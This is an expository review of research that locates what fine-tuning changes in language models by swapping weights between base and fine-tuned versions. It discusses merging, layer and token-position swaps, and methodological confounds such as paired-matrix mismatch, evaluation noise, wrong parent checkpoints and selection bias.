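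The layout was similar across the six tasks, but the components differed. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons selected for one instruction, performance usually improved most on that instruction and only partly on the others. The study therefore identifies partly separate sets of weights for six formatting rules, not a general set for instruction following.

### How reliable are the neuron rankings?

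The first-order shortcut agreed with exact swaps more consistently for attention heads than for neurons. In each of the three models, the two methods shared about 13 of their top 20 heads, but their agreement on neurons fell sharply in the two larger models. For the heads of the 13-billion-weight model, the shortcut took 16 seconds, while exact swaps took 52 minutes.

In the main text, Sun and colleagues describe the shortcut as a filter that selects candidates for exact swaps. According to the appendix, however, they took the neuron rankings directly from the shortcut and ran exact single-neuron swaps in only a few cases, to compare the methods. Their map of important neurons is therefore an estimate, and in the larger models, exact swaps might replace about half of the top neurons on the list.

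This problem affects the group tests less, because the researchers actually copied the selected neurons' weights into the base model and measured the result. A poor ranking would make a group less effective, but it couldn't create an effect that the copied weights don't have. The evidence that the selected neurons help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are the most important ones.

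### What an internal direction leaves out

A score based on layer 17 depends only on computation up to that layer, so swapping anything in the ten or so layers above it has no effect on the score, however much it changes the answer. Sun and colleagues use the second score for those layers, but the two scores measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether early or late neurons matter more. The finding that the important neurons are early applies only to the layers below the chosen layer.

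The direction also comes from the fine-tuned model. If a hybrid followed an instruction through a different internal mechanism, its similarity to that direction might not rise, and the swap would appear to have failed. The score uses only one position in the text, so it doesn't show whether the hybrid keeps following the instruction throughout an answer, which could run to 512 tokens.

Most IFEval instructions gave directions too weak to use, so the study covers only instructions that a single direction represents well. Instructions that the model represents in a more scattered way might depend on weights elsewhere.

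Sun and colleagues also tested behaviour by copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models. The hybrids regained a substantial part of the fine-tuned models' IFEval performance, and components chosen by weight swaps did better than those chosen by activation patching. Ranking by the direction therefore finds weights that affect instruction following, though it may miss others. Ranking the smallest model's 672 heads by IFEval accuracy as well as by the direction would show how much it misses, but would require generating answers from 672 hybrids.

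### Do the scores help to merge models?

If the scores identify the weights behind a skill, they should also help a developer combine several fine-tuned models. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models derived from Llama-2-13B, one trained on instructions, one on mathematics and one on code. For each head or neuron $c$, the merged model takes a weighted average of their weights. If $s_k(c)$ is the component's score in model $k$, that model's share is

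$$\alpha_k(c) = \frac{\max(s_k(c), 0)}{\sum_j \max(s_j(c), 0)}$$

If a neuron scores 0.06 in the instruction model and 0.02 in the mathematics model, the merged neuron is 75% instruction and 25% mathematics. A model with a negative score contributes nothing, and if no score is positive, all the models contribute equally.

The researchers compared this with a plain average and five published merging methods on six benchmarks. The table gives average scores across all six, as well as averages without IFEval calculated from the same results.

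| Models merged | Six tests, best other method | Six tests, merge guided by scores | Without IFEval, best other method | Without IFEval, merge guided by scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 34.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.7 | 33.2 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 36.7 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| All three | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.9 |

The guided merge had the best overall average in three of the four combinations, but another method did better every time when IFEval, the instruction-following test, was left out. Scores that locate instruction-following weights should ideally give an advantage only in instruction following, as happened here. However, the localisation experiments also used IFEval tasks, so a different test of instruction following would be more convincing.

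Keeping the instruction model's important parts intact can't by itself explain the size of the IFEval gain. The merge of the code and instruction models scored 54.0, while the instruction model alone scored 35.5. Even a plain average of the two models scored 40.3, so the instruction model's changes may work better on this test when weakened. Shuffling the importance scores among components of the same type and repeating the merge would show how much of the gain depended on identifying the right components.

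### Swapping blocks of layers in OLMo 2

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped larger parts, replacing blocks of layers in the base model with fine-tuned ones and vice versa. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and Mistral-7B because these releases include a version that has had supervised fine-tuning but no later stage of training.

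They tested the hybrids on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), encyclopaedia text (WikiText), programming (HumanEval), conversation (MT-Bench) and toxic language (ToxiGen). They describe an inverted-U pattern across these benchmarks, in which swapping the early or late layers lowered the score and swapping middle layers sometimes raised it slightly. Their worked example is OLMo 2 13B on MMLU with the base model's output head. Swapping the first fifth of its layers changed accuracy by −0.001, the last fifth by −0.002 and the middle layers by +0.003.

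These changes are tiny. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so a gain of 0.003 would mean about 42 more correct answers. At an accuracy of around 65%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.004. A paired comparison could detect smaller differences because both models answer the same questions, but readers can't tell whether this gain is real unless Zhao and colleagues report error bars for that comparison.

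MMLU is also a poor test of instruction following. It mostly measures knowledge from pretraining, so scores before and after supervised fine-tuning may differ too little to show what a swapped block recovers. MT-Bench is a better test, but the swap tests did not include IFEval, which Zhao and colleagues used elsewhere in the study. The swaps are therefore weak evidence about where OLMo 2 learned to follow instructions.

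Zhao and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold what fine-tuning adds. To support this, they divided each model into five blocks and trained a low-rank adapter on only some of them. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B reached 37.5% when they trained only the second block, against 28% when they trained every layer. In the 13-billion-weight model, training the three middle blocks gave 30%, compared with 27% for every layer and 22% for only the first block. These differences are much larger than in the swaps, but they concern mathematics, and they show where a restricted adapter works well, which may not be where ordinary fine-tuning puts its changes.

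The weights changed most near the output. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B on another dataset, the attention matrices in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers. The internal activations of the official base and fine-tuned models also differed most in the last layers, but neither measurement shows which layers are responsible for a skill.

### Swapping weights at particular words

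Newly learned facts allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can invent facts that the base model can't know. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, an earlier version of *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) made up 1,000 films and randomly paired real actors as their stars. They wrote ten short texts about each film, some like news articles and some like questions with answers. They then trained four small models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) on these texts for up to ten passes, and tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

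In their simplest swaps, the model uses all of its fine-tuned weights on some tokens and all of its base weights on the others. The program processes the prompt one token at a time. For each token, it loads the selected weights, runs the model, stores the resulting keys and values, and then restores the base weights. It reuses the stored keys and values when processing later tokens.

If the fine-tuned weights process "Brad Pitt" and the base weights process "with", attention from "with" to the name uses the base model's queries and the fine-tuned model's keys and values. Swapping weights at a name can therefore affect every later token. No tokens follow the last one, so swapping the key and value matrices there affects only that token's attention to itself. Almost all the effect of a swap at the last token must come from the query matrices, the attention output matrices and the MLPs.

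### Two routes to a fact

The important positions were the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. Using fine-tuned weights only at these positions restored all or nearly all of the fine-tuned performance in all four models. Using them only at the other positions gave results close to zero, about the same as the base model.

Nief and colleagues explain this with two routes. In *enrichment*, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the first actor's name, and the model then reads that information at the last token. In *recall*, the fine-tuned weights supply the co-star at the last token, without any such information from the name.

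The two routes are partly redundant, because each sometimes worked alone, but for many facts a model needed both. Gemma scored 53% with fine-tuned weights at only the last token, compared with 100% for the complete fine-tuned model. GPT-2 XL scored 28% with fine-tuned weights at only the first name. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the two older models.

The other words sometimes mattered too. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, using fine-tuned weights everywhere except the first name worked much better than using them only at the last token, so the words in between can apparently pick up some of the information. GPT-2 XL also kept a noticeable part of its performance with base weights at the last token, unlike the other three models. Nief and colleagues leave these additional routes for later work.

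They did rule out the simpler explanation that grammar mattered more than position. The last token in the film sentence is the preposition "with", which belongs to the relation between the actors, so they tried a question whose answer began "An actor named" and found a similar pattern. The pattern also held for invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts, where the new facts contradicted what the model might already have known.

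The strength of each route depended on training. Nief and colleagues retrained the models with a learning rate ten times lower and added ordinary web text and film reviews to reduce damage to the models' other knowledge. The two routes still worked together, but each alone was weaker than after the first training run. The 53% for Gemma may partly reflect how intensively it was trained on the facts in that first run.

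### Which matrices recall the fact

Position swaps show where in the text the fine-tuned weights matter, but each swap applies the whole delta there. To find which matrices are responsible for recall, Nief and colleagues used the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A starred with B" often can't complete "B starred with". They trained one model on sentences in a single order and another on both orders, then copied weights from the second into the first at the last token. Both models had learned the form of the task, so the copied weights mainly had to supply the missing direction of each fact.

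In Gemma and Llama, copying only the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as copying entire layers. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Without the output matrices, top-five accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Copying the output matrices with either the MLP's up matrices or its down matrices recovered part of the performance, but good recall required both the up and down matrices.

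In another experiment, Nief and colleagues combined three models. They replaced some parts of the base model with parts from a *task model*, trained on similar sentences about other actors, and some with parts from a *relation model*, trained on the facts in the test. At the last token, the upper half of the network used the task model's query, key and value matrices and the relation model's output matrices and MLPs. At the first actor's name, they tried different parts of the task model.

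Using the task model's attention weights at the name gave 63% accuracy in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Using its MLP weights there instead gave about the same accuracy as using the base model's weights. The task model had never seen these actors' films, so its attention weights must have helped in a general way, perhaps by making the name easier to use at the last token. This complicates the idea of enrichment, because fine-tuned weights at the name can improve the answer without adding the fact there.

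In earlier ablation experiments, Geva and colleagues found that disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling the MLPs did. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the method, since their swaps left attention working.

### What top-five accuracy conceals

In these experiments, an answer counts as correct if the right token is among the model's five most probable next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this lenient rule because a model might reasonably continue with a film title or "the", or split its probability between "Rob" and "Robert". Hybrids also tended to assign high probability to common words, and a stricter rule would count this as failure to recall the fact.

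The rule can hide a large difference between a model that has some trace of a fact and one that can state it. The paper includes five randomly chosen examples from Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the last token.

| Correct token | Its probability | Most probable token | Its probability | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth | 4.0% | Julie | 49.5% | Yes |
| Uta | 0.8% | John | 90.1% | Yes |
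| Jennifer | 70.6% | Jennifer | 70.6% | Yes |
| Marcia | 1.7% | John | 15.2% | No |
| Heather | 3.5% | Ly | 91.6% | Yes |

Four of the five examples count as correct, but the model would normally give the right name in only one. Five examples are too few to estimate a rate, but Nief and colleagues found the same weakness in the full results. When they counted only the most probable token, the general pattern remained, but each route on its own was weaker.

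The cut-off can also exclude answers that are nearly as probable as those it includes. In a Llama example with base weights at the first name, the correct answer, "Lindsay", had a probability of 2.4% but counted as wrong because it came sixth, just behind "Alexander" at 2.5%. Comparing the correct co-star's probability with those of the other actors in the training data would avoid the cut-off and ignore the probability the hybrid gives to words such as "the".

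### Why the locations differ

| Study | What the researchers swapped | Main score | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Single heads and neurons, then groups of them | Similarity to an internal direction, or to the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities | Early neurons, middle heads and late neurons |
| Zhao and colleagues | Blocks of layers | Benchmark scores | Middle layers, by a very small margin |
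| Nief and colleagues | Whole layers or selected matrices at chosen words | Correct token among the top five | The first name and the last token, with late output matrices and MLPs important for recall |

The results disagree partly because the experiments swap different units. The first fifth of OLMo 2 13B contains eight layers. If a few thousand neurons in those layers helped with an instruction, swapping the whole block would copy them along with every other change there, including any that work badly next to base layers. The block could therefore show a small loss even if some of its neurons produce a gain. Position swaps also vary the weights by token, so the same MLP can have fine-tuned weights at the actor's name and base weights at the next word.

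The scores differ even more. A model's MMLU score could stay the same after a swap that made it start obeying formatting instructions, so the OLMo 2 results don't contradict the evidence for early neurons in Llama. If Nief and colleagues had measured recall by similarity to a direction in the middle of the network, the MLPs in the last quarter would have scored zero.

Some of the gap may also reflect a real difference between instructions and facts. A model has to apply a formatting rule throughout its answer, so training plausibly changes how the early and middle layers process the instruction. It needs a co-star's name only once, and late layers can supply it just before the answer. But the skill, the unit and the score all differ between these studies, so their results can't separate this explanation from the effect of using different methods.

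## What else can produce the measured effect?

A hybrid model's score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the swapped weights learned. For example, weights from the two models may work badly together, or the change in score may be no larger than the noise in the test. Researchers can check for each of these problems, but few published studies check for all of them.

### Matrices that work in pairs

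Mismatch arises when a swapped part no longer suits the weights around it. In attention, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that for any invertible matrix $P$,

$$(W_Q P)\,(W_K P^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

A model could replace its query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, with $W_Q P$ and $W_K P^{-\top}$ and behave exactly as before. In the simplest case, this multiplies every query by some number and divides every key by the same number.

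Suppose each matrix is a single number, and the current token has an input of 1. It can attend to two earlier tokens, whose inputs are 2 and 0. Training has doubled the query weight and halved the key weight.

| Model | Query weight | Key weight | Product | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 88% |
| Fine-tuned query, base key | 2 | 1 | 2 | 98% |
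| Base query, fine-tuned key | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |

The base and fine-tuned models behave identically, so there is no change in behaviour to locate, yet both hybrids behave differently. If training had instead changed both weights to −1, the product of the two weights in either hybrid would be −1, and the hybrid would give the first token only 12% of its attention.

Normalisation layers create the same problem. They multiply each channel of the residual stream by a learned gain before passing it to the next weight matrices. If training doubled one channel's gain and halved the weights that multiply that channel, the model's behaviour would not change. But copying only the gain into the base model would double that channel's contribution to the queries, keys and values. In a model with one channel, the attention scores would be four times too large and the values twice too large.

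*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes two more pairs that can be rescaled this way: the value and output matrices, and the MLP's up and down matrices. Several of the swaps described earlier split such pairs. Shao and Wu copied the output matrices in one swap and the query, key and value matrices in another, so both swaps separated values from outputs. Sun and colleagues' head swaps separated queries from keys as well. Liao and colleagues kept the value and output matrices together.

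### Why fine-tuned models usually still fit their base

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so any such rescaling is usually small. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) measured the length of the delta relative to the base weights in eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The average was 0.006 for Mistral-7B, 0.015 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. If the whole delta were a rescaling of queries against keys, swapping only the queries in the earlier example would raise the attention from 88.1% to 88.4% at a relative length of 0.015, and to 91% at 0.156.

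Wang also checked whether post-training changes the order of neurons. In one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base and instruction-tuned weights had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 (the value for weights that point in the same direction). Shuffling the base model's neurons left the output unchanged but reduced the similarity to 0.002. Post-training had therefore kept the neurons in order. Cosine similarity is less useful for detecting mismatched normalisation gains. When Wang randomly rescaled the gains and compensated in the next matrices, the similarity of the attention weights stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, while their relative distance from the base grew by a factor of 7 to 23.

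Another way to test compatibility is to mix two models' weights in gradually changing proportions and check for a *barrier*, a rise in loss along the way. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures the barrier as the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the two models. It studies independently trained models, whose coordinates must be aligned first. Base and fine-tuned models usually need no alignment, and *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found no sharp barriers between them.

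Wang's version of this test is close to a swap experiment. It gradually moves one block at a time from its fine-tuned values to its base values and measures the loss on Wikipedia text along the way. In four pairs of models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, no block raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats, even when fully reverted. These models therefore predict ordinary text about equally well with any single block reverted.

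In Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, moving the last block raised the loss by up to 2.76 nats, and moving all the blocks together raised it by 2.68. The true base model is unlikely to predict Wikipedia text that badly, so Wang apparently left the embeddings, final normalisation layer and output head at their fine-tuned values. If so, most of the increase came from joining base blocks to a fine-tuned output stage.

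Other results also show that fine-tuning two models from the same checkpoint does not guarantee a smooth path between them. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents such a path as a corollary of a theorem, but the proof assumes that the low-loss region around the models is roughly convex. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp barrier between two adapters trained from the same base, one of them with direct preference optimisation. Part of that barrier may come from the scoring method, which counts only a final answer placed straight after the question and so penalises a model trained to write a long solution first.

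Pretraining length, model size and the number of layers swapped can also affect the result. In *Diffract* (2026), models trained further from one checkpoint on different kinds of text could be averaged more successfully when the original pretraining was longer and the model larger. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) found that averaging a single layer always caused an insignificant loss barrier compared with averaging the whole model, but averaging groups of middle layers tended to create a barrier. Swapping ten layers together can therefore fail even if swapping each one alone works.

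These interpolation tests mostly move whole layers or models, which keeps queries with their keys, so they support swapping whole blocks more than swapping one type of matrix. To test for mismatch when swapping one type, a researcher can swap each matrix alone and then both together. If swapping both improves the score by much more than the sum of the two separate effects, mismatch is a possible cause, although the two changes may also need each other. Kim balances the sizes of paired matrices before computing importance scores from gradients. Balancing both parents this way before a swap would remove differences in scale without changing either model's behaviour, so any resulting change in the hybrid's score would be due to mismatch.

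Mismatch usually lowers a hybrid's score, which makes a part look more necessary in a reversion and less sufficient in a retention. It could explain the failed output-matrix graft at 7 billion weights. But it can't easily explain a high recovery or a reversion that leaves the score unchanged, and the CLIP chart model produced both.

### Damage that looks like a lost skill

A reversion can make a model worse at everything. If the researcher tests only mathematics, general damage will look like a loss of mathematical skill. Such damage could explain the collapse that Ye and colleagues saw after restoring the first four layers of LLaMA-3-8B.

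Lee and colleagues tested their reasoning grafts on text prediction and factual recall. Perplexity on Wikipedia passages changed by −3.1 to +1.3, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, changed by −5.0 to +2.8 percentage points. Most of the grafted models were therefore not badly damaged, but the largest drop in accuracy is equivalent to 25 fewer correct answers out of 500.

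Total accuracy can also stay the same when a graft damages the model, because new correct answers offset new mistakes. When Lee and colleagues grafted layers 10 to 17 from a reasoning model into the medical model UltraMedical, its accuracy on 1,273 medical questions did not change, because 134 answers went from wrong to right and another 134 went from right to wrong. Across their six main models, grafts at the chosen layers preserved correct answers on 91.9% of the problems the model had already solved, compared with 82.2% for grafts that did not overlap those layers.

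Some of these reversals would happen without any graft, because the models' outputs are partly random. The share of correct answers that an unmodified model keeps on a second run would be the right baseline for judging whether 91.9% indicates any damage. The difference between the two kinds of graft is more informative, since random reversals should affect both.

The control task needs to resemble the target task in format and difficulty. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, did this within a single dataset. They gave 15% of the training examples in classification tasks wrong labels, then fine-tuned small language models on the data, so the models had to memorise the errors. Next, they swapped in layers from models trained on the correct labels, counted how many wrong labels each hybrid forgot, and checked its answers to the other 85% of the examples.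 The average error on those was 0.3%, which rules out general damage as an explanation for the forgetting.

A broad benchmark is suitable for detecting a broken model only if the fine-tuned skill hardly affects its scores. Wang built a program that saves memory by letting two versions of a model share blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions could share all 28 blocks and keep at least 94% of the unshared version's scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense. So these tests would reveal a broken model, but they can hardly measure how much instruction tuning a swap has removed.

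Fluent text is weak evidence that a model can still reason at length, because one early mistake can ruin the answer. A stricter test would add random noise to the fine-tuned model's weights until its perplexity rose as much as it did after the reversion. If the noise lowered the mathematics score by as much as the reversion did, the reversion would provide no evidence of a part specific to mathematics. If the noisy model did much better at mathematics than the reverted one, at least part of the reverted model's loss would be specific to mathematics.

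A defender of the method can reply that general damage to the model never explains an improvement. An improvement from keeping a part's fine-tuned weights is therefore more convincing evidence than a drop in performance from restoring its base weights, unless the improvement is only a change in answer format.

### Subsets that differ in size as well as place

Comparisons between parts are fair only if swapping each part has a similar chance of affecting the score. An MLP contains more weights than an attention output matrix, and fine-tuning may have changed one layer much more than another. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits columns of weight matrices to change a model's factual answers, uses a random control with the same number of edited columns. Lee and colleagues compared grafts of equal width at many positions. Neither control matches the size of the delta.

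A chosen subset might hold 10% of the weights but 40% of the delta, measured by the sum of its squared entries. A random tenth of the weights will hold only about 10% of the delta, so the comparison is with a change about a quarter of the size. A better control would group the weights in each layer by how much fine-tuning changed them, then randomly draw as many from each group as the chosen subset contains.

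The size of a delta is an imperfect measure, though, because it depends on how scale is split within the same pairs of weights that cause mismatch. Doubling the queries and halving the keys in both parents doubles the query delta and halves the key delta without changing behaviour. Dividing each delta by the size of its base matrix removes this effect, but not the effect of rescaled normalisation gains. A researcher can avoid the problem by matching subsets on how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

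The control should have the same structure as the tested part. Swapping randomly scattered weights breaks up nearly every pair of matrices in the model, while swapping a whole attention head keeps most of its connections intact. The fairest control for a head is therefore a set of other heads, and for a block of layers, other blocks.

The number of controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the chosen subset were no different from random ones, it would still beat all of them one time in eleven with ten random subsets, and one time in twenty with nineteen.

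Matching random subsets on the size of their weight changes can remove part of the explanation. If training changed the attention output matrices most because changes there were most useful, the size of those changes is part of the explanation. Reporting both kinds of control resolves this. Random subsets matched only on count show whether the location is unusual, and those matched on size show whether anything besides the amount of change makes it unusual.

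### A base that is not the parent

The delta describes a training stage only if the base model is the checkpoint from which that stage began. Suppose a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.53 afterwards, but the researcher uses a different base model, in which it is 0.35. The true delta is 0.03, but the measured delta is 0.18, and the other 0.15 comes from the difference between the starting checkpoint and the model used in its place. Reverting the weight would then set it to 0.35 instead of 0.50.

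The Qwen2.5 family shows how large this error can be. Its Coder and Math models started from the general Qwen2.5 base models but were then trained much further on code or mathematics. Wang found cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.75 between these specialised models and the general base models, compared with more than 0.99 for ordinary instruction tuning. Moving a single block of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards the general base raised the loss by up to 6.52 nats, which multiplies perplexity by nearly 700. In Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the same change raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of the 28 blocks.

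Shao and Wu correctly used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the parent of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. A researcher who used the general Qwen2.5-1.5B would mostly measure the effects of the mathematics training that came before DeepSeek's. Comparing the fine-tuned model with every plausible parent and choosing the closest would prevent this mistake. But it would not always distinguish neighbouring checkpoints, such as those before and after a short stage of preference training, so the developer's release notes also matter.

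Swapping weights also can't separate the effects of several training stages combined into one delta. If supervised fine-tuning raises a weight by 0.03 and reinforcement learning lowers it by 0.03, the total delta is zero, so swapping that weight has no effect even though both stages changed it. More often, the stages' changes will partly add up, and we can't tell from a successful swap which stage was responsible.

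Sometimes the best reference is another fine-tuned model rather than the base model. Dankers and Titov compared models trained with the same random seed on the same examples, with only some labels changed, so the difference between the models reflects the wrong labels and not the rest of the fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that isolating changes specific to reasoning would require comparisons with other forms of post-training.

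Having the right reference model matters little to someone who only wants a better model, because weights grafted from a distant relative are useful if they improve it. The right reference is necessary only for claiming that a particular stage of training put a skill in a particular part of the model.

### Format and answer length

A base model may have seen a chat template's special tokens rarely or never, so its vectors for them can be almost arbitrary. A hybrid with base embeddings and fine-tuned layers then receives meaningless signals at the start of every chat prompt, and may fail a mathematics test even if the layers responsible for mathematics work well. A hybrid can also score higher on the test when its fine-tuned embeddings or late layers supply only the answer format.

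A few extra hybrids can separate these effects. The researcher swaps only the embeddings and output head in one hybrid, only the tested part in another, and both in a third, then runs every model once with the chat template and once with plain text. An effect depends on the format if it appears only with the template or only when the embeddings are also swapped.

The measured effect also depends on how answers are graded. Lee and colleagues graded each mathematical answer twice, once with a program that extracted it and once with a language model. Another language model resolved disagreements and could accept a correct answer written in ordinary prose. This makes it less likely that their grafts gained points merely for putting answers in a box. Their TriviaQA test was more lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in up to 400 tokens. A graft that makes answers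 longer gives the model more chances to mention the name.

A limit on response length can raise or lower a score. Yoon and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 50 mathematics problems, always taking the most probable next token. It solved 18 problems with a limit of 256 tokens but only 15 with 512. The base version solved 5 with a limit of 32 tokens and 3 with any limit of 128 or more. Each model should have written the same opening under every limit, so the models apparently replaced or obscured some correct answers when they could write more. A swap that affected only where the model stops writing could therefore gain or lose several problems on this test.

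Post-training also teaches format, and users benefit from a model that stops at the right time. This is a reason to report an effect on format under its own name, but not to count it as reasoning.

### Noise in the score

Even a tiny change to the weights can alter a benchmark score. In *Rethinking Local Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) added random changes about one five-millionth the size of the weights to the first 14 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over three random perturbations, the changes in score ranged from −1.46 points on GSM8K to +1.29 points on the instruction-following test IFEval. Six of the seven scores fell, and the typical shift, up or down, was about 0.9 points.

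Shi and colleagues conclude that very small changes in early layers can noticeably change benchmark scores. Their result may reflect the evaluation more than those layers. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1, and the changes here were about 600 times smaller than that rounding error. If Shi and colleagues stored the model in bfloat16, nearly all the changes would have disappeared. The 0.91-point fall on MMLU is also surprisingly large, at well over 100 of about 14,000 questions. A difference in hardware or batch size between the two evaluations might explain some of it. The paper doesn't report the spread between the three perturbations.

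In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation noise without changing the weights. They ran four models in 12 settings that combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always produced the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points.

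| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | MATH-500, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.13 |

The noise comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In one example, "know" and "have" were almost equally likely to be the next word. Two runs produced different words there, and their solutions diverged afterward. Reasoning models vary the most because they write thousands of tokens and often reach such near-ties.

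The difference between two models' scores includes noise from both. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score, or about 13 points for the first model on AIME. Shao and Wu measured a gain of 13.3 points on that test, although their models were smaller and the noise may differ.

Running the models in 32-bit precision, which Yuan and colleagues recommend when there is only one run, makes a single score repeatable. But the measured effect of a swap can be repeatable and still be an accident of the particular problems tested. The swap changes the weights, and even an irrelevant change can decide a near-tie between possible next tokens and so change the rest of the solution. Sampling many answers to each problem, which they recommend when resources allow, averages out many such accidents.

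To find a test's noise level, a researcher can repeat the unmodified model's evaluation and score several copies with tiny random perturbations. A swap needs to change the score by clearly more than these perturbations do. Many published effects are well above this level. In Liao and colleagues' satellite experiment, retaining one set of weights raised accuracy by 44 points, and the classifier generates no text in which small errors could accumulate.

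### Choosing the best of many swaps

Testing many hybrids on the same questions and reporting the best one selects for luck as well as skill. For example, in experiments with Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, Yoon and colleagues ranked the matrices by how much their output strength differed between the two models during answering. They then copied the top *K* matrices from the model with the higher score into the other. For each limit on answer length, they tried five values of *K* and reported the best. All the scores come from 50 MATH-500 problems, so they are easier to assess as counts.

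| Token limit | Receiving model | Donor model | Best hybrid | Matrices copied | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 300% |
| 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 100% |
| 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 64 | 71.4% |
| 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 8 | Undefined |
| 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 100% |

The hybrid reached 300% recovery by solving only three more problems than the receiving model. The parents' scores differed by one problem, so each additional correct answer added 100 percentage points. The test also had a limit of 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for a solution. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless interpret the recovery as a sign that the copied matrices and the rest of the model work together to exceed both parents.

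Chance could produce gains of this size. Suppose a transplant adds no ability but changes whether four of the 50 answers are correct, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The best of five such hybrids would gain at least two problems 85% of the time, and 2.2 problems on average. The five reported gains average 2.6 problems. This calculation treats the hybrids as independent, but the larger sets of matrices contain the smaller ones, so the advantage from picking the best is probably somewhat smaller.

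The direction of each transplant adds to the bias. The newer model was the donor at limits of 32 and 512 tokens, and the older model was the donor at the other three, including 256, where the two tied. A model that scores lower on 50 problems has often been unlucky on some of them, so a hybrid that answers slightly differently will tend to beat that score even if the transplant is useless.

The largest transplant appears to test whether the hybrid behaves like the donor, rather than provide evidence about a small set of matrices. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers, and the swap copies 128 matrices, 64 from attention and 64 from the MLPs. If each layer has two of each, the swap replaces all of them and leaves only the embeddings, normalisation layers and output head unchanged.

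Yoon and colleagues report no transplant of randomly chosen matrices. They also report no results on fresh problems, though the remaining 450 problems in MATH-500 would have allowed a simple check. They report no test outside mathematics, so their claim that the model keeps most of its other abilities remains untested. Lee and colleagues chose layers based on activations instead of accuracy, and tested their grafts on problems they had not used to make that choice.

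Some evidence still supports the transplants. Yoon and colleagues ranked the matrices by activations and used scores only to choose how many to transplant and in which direction. The gain of five problems at 128 tokens is larger than chance would usually produce under the assumptions above. In their Gemma experiment, the instruction-tuned model was much better than the base model at the three longest token limits, so the direction was clear there. The best hybrids solved 5, 6 and 7 problems at those limits, while the base model solved 3 each time. For practical purposes, it is reasonable to try many combinations and keep the best, as long as the gain holds on new problems.

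### Trials with a known answer

A researcher can also test the method itself by controlling which layers training changes. Dankers and Titov trained all 12 layers of their models on one task, but trained only two layers (the first two, the sixth and seventh, or the last two) on a second task, which included the wrong labels. They then tried to identify the two layers with four methods.

Layer swapping and retraining layers on correctly labelled examples were both almost always right. Gradient size and *probing* (training a small classifier to detect the mislabelled examples from a layer's activations) picked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time. Kim's work suggests that gradient size did poorly partly because rescaling a pair of matrices changes the size of their gradients without changing what the model does.

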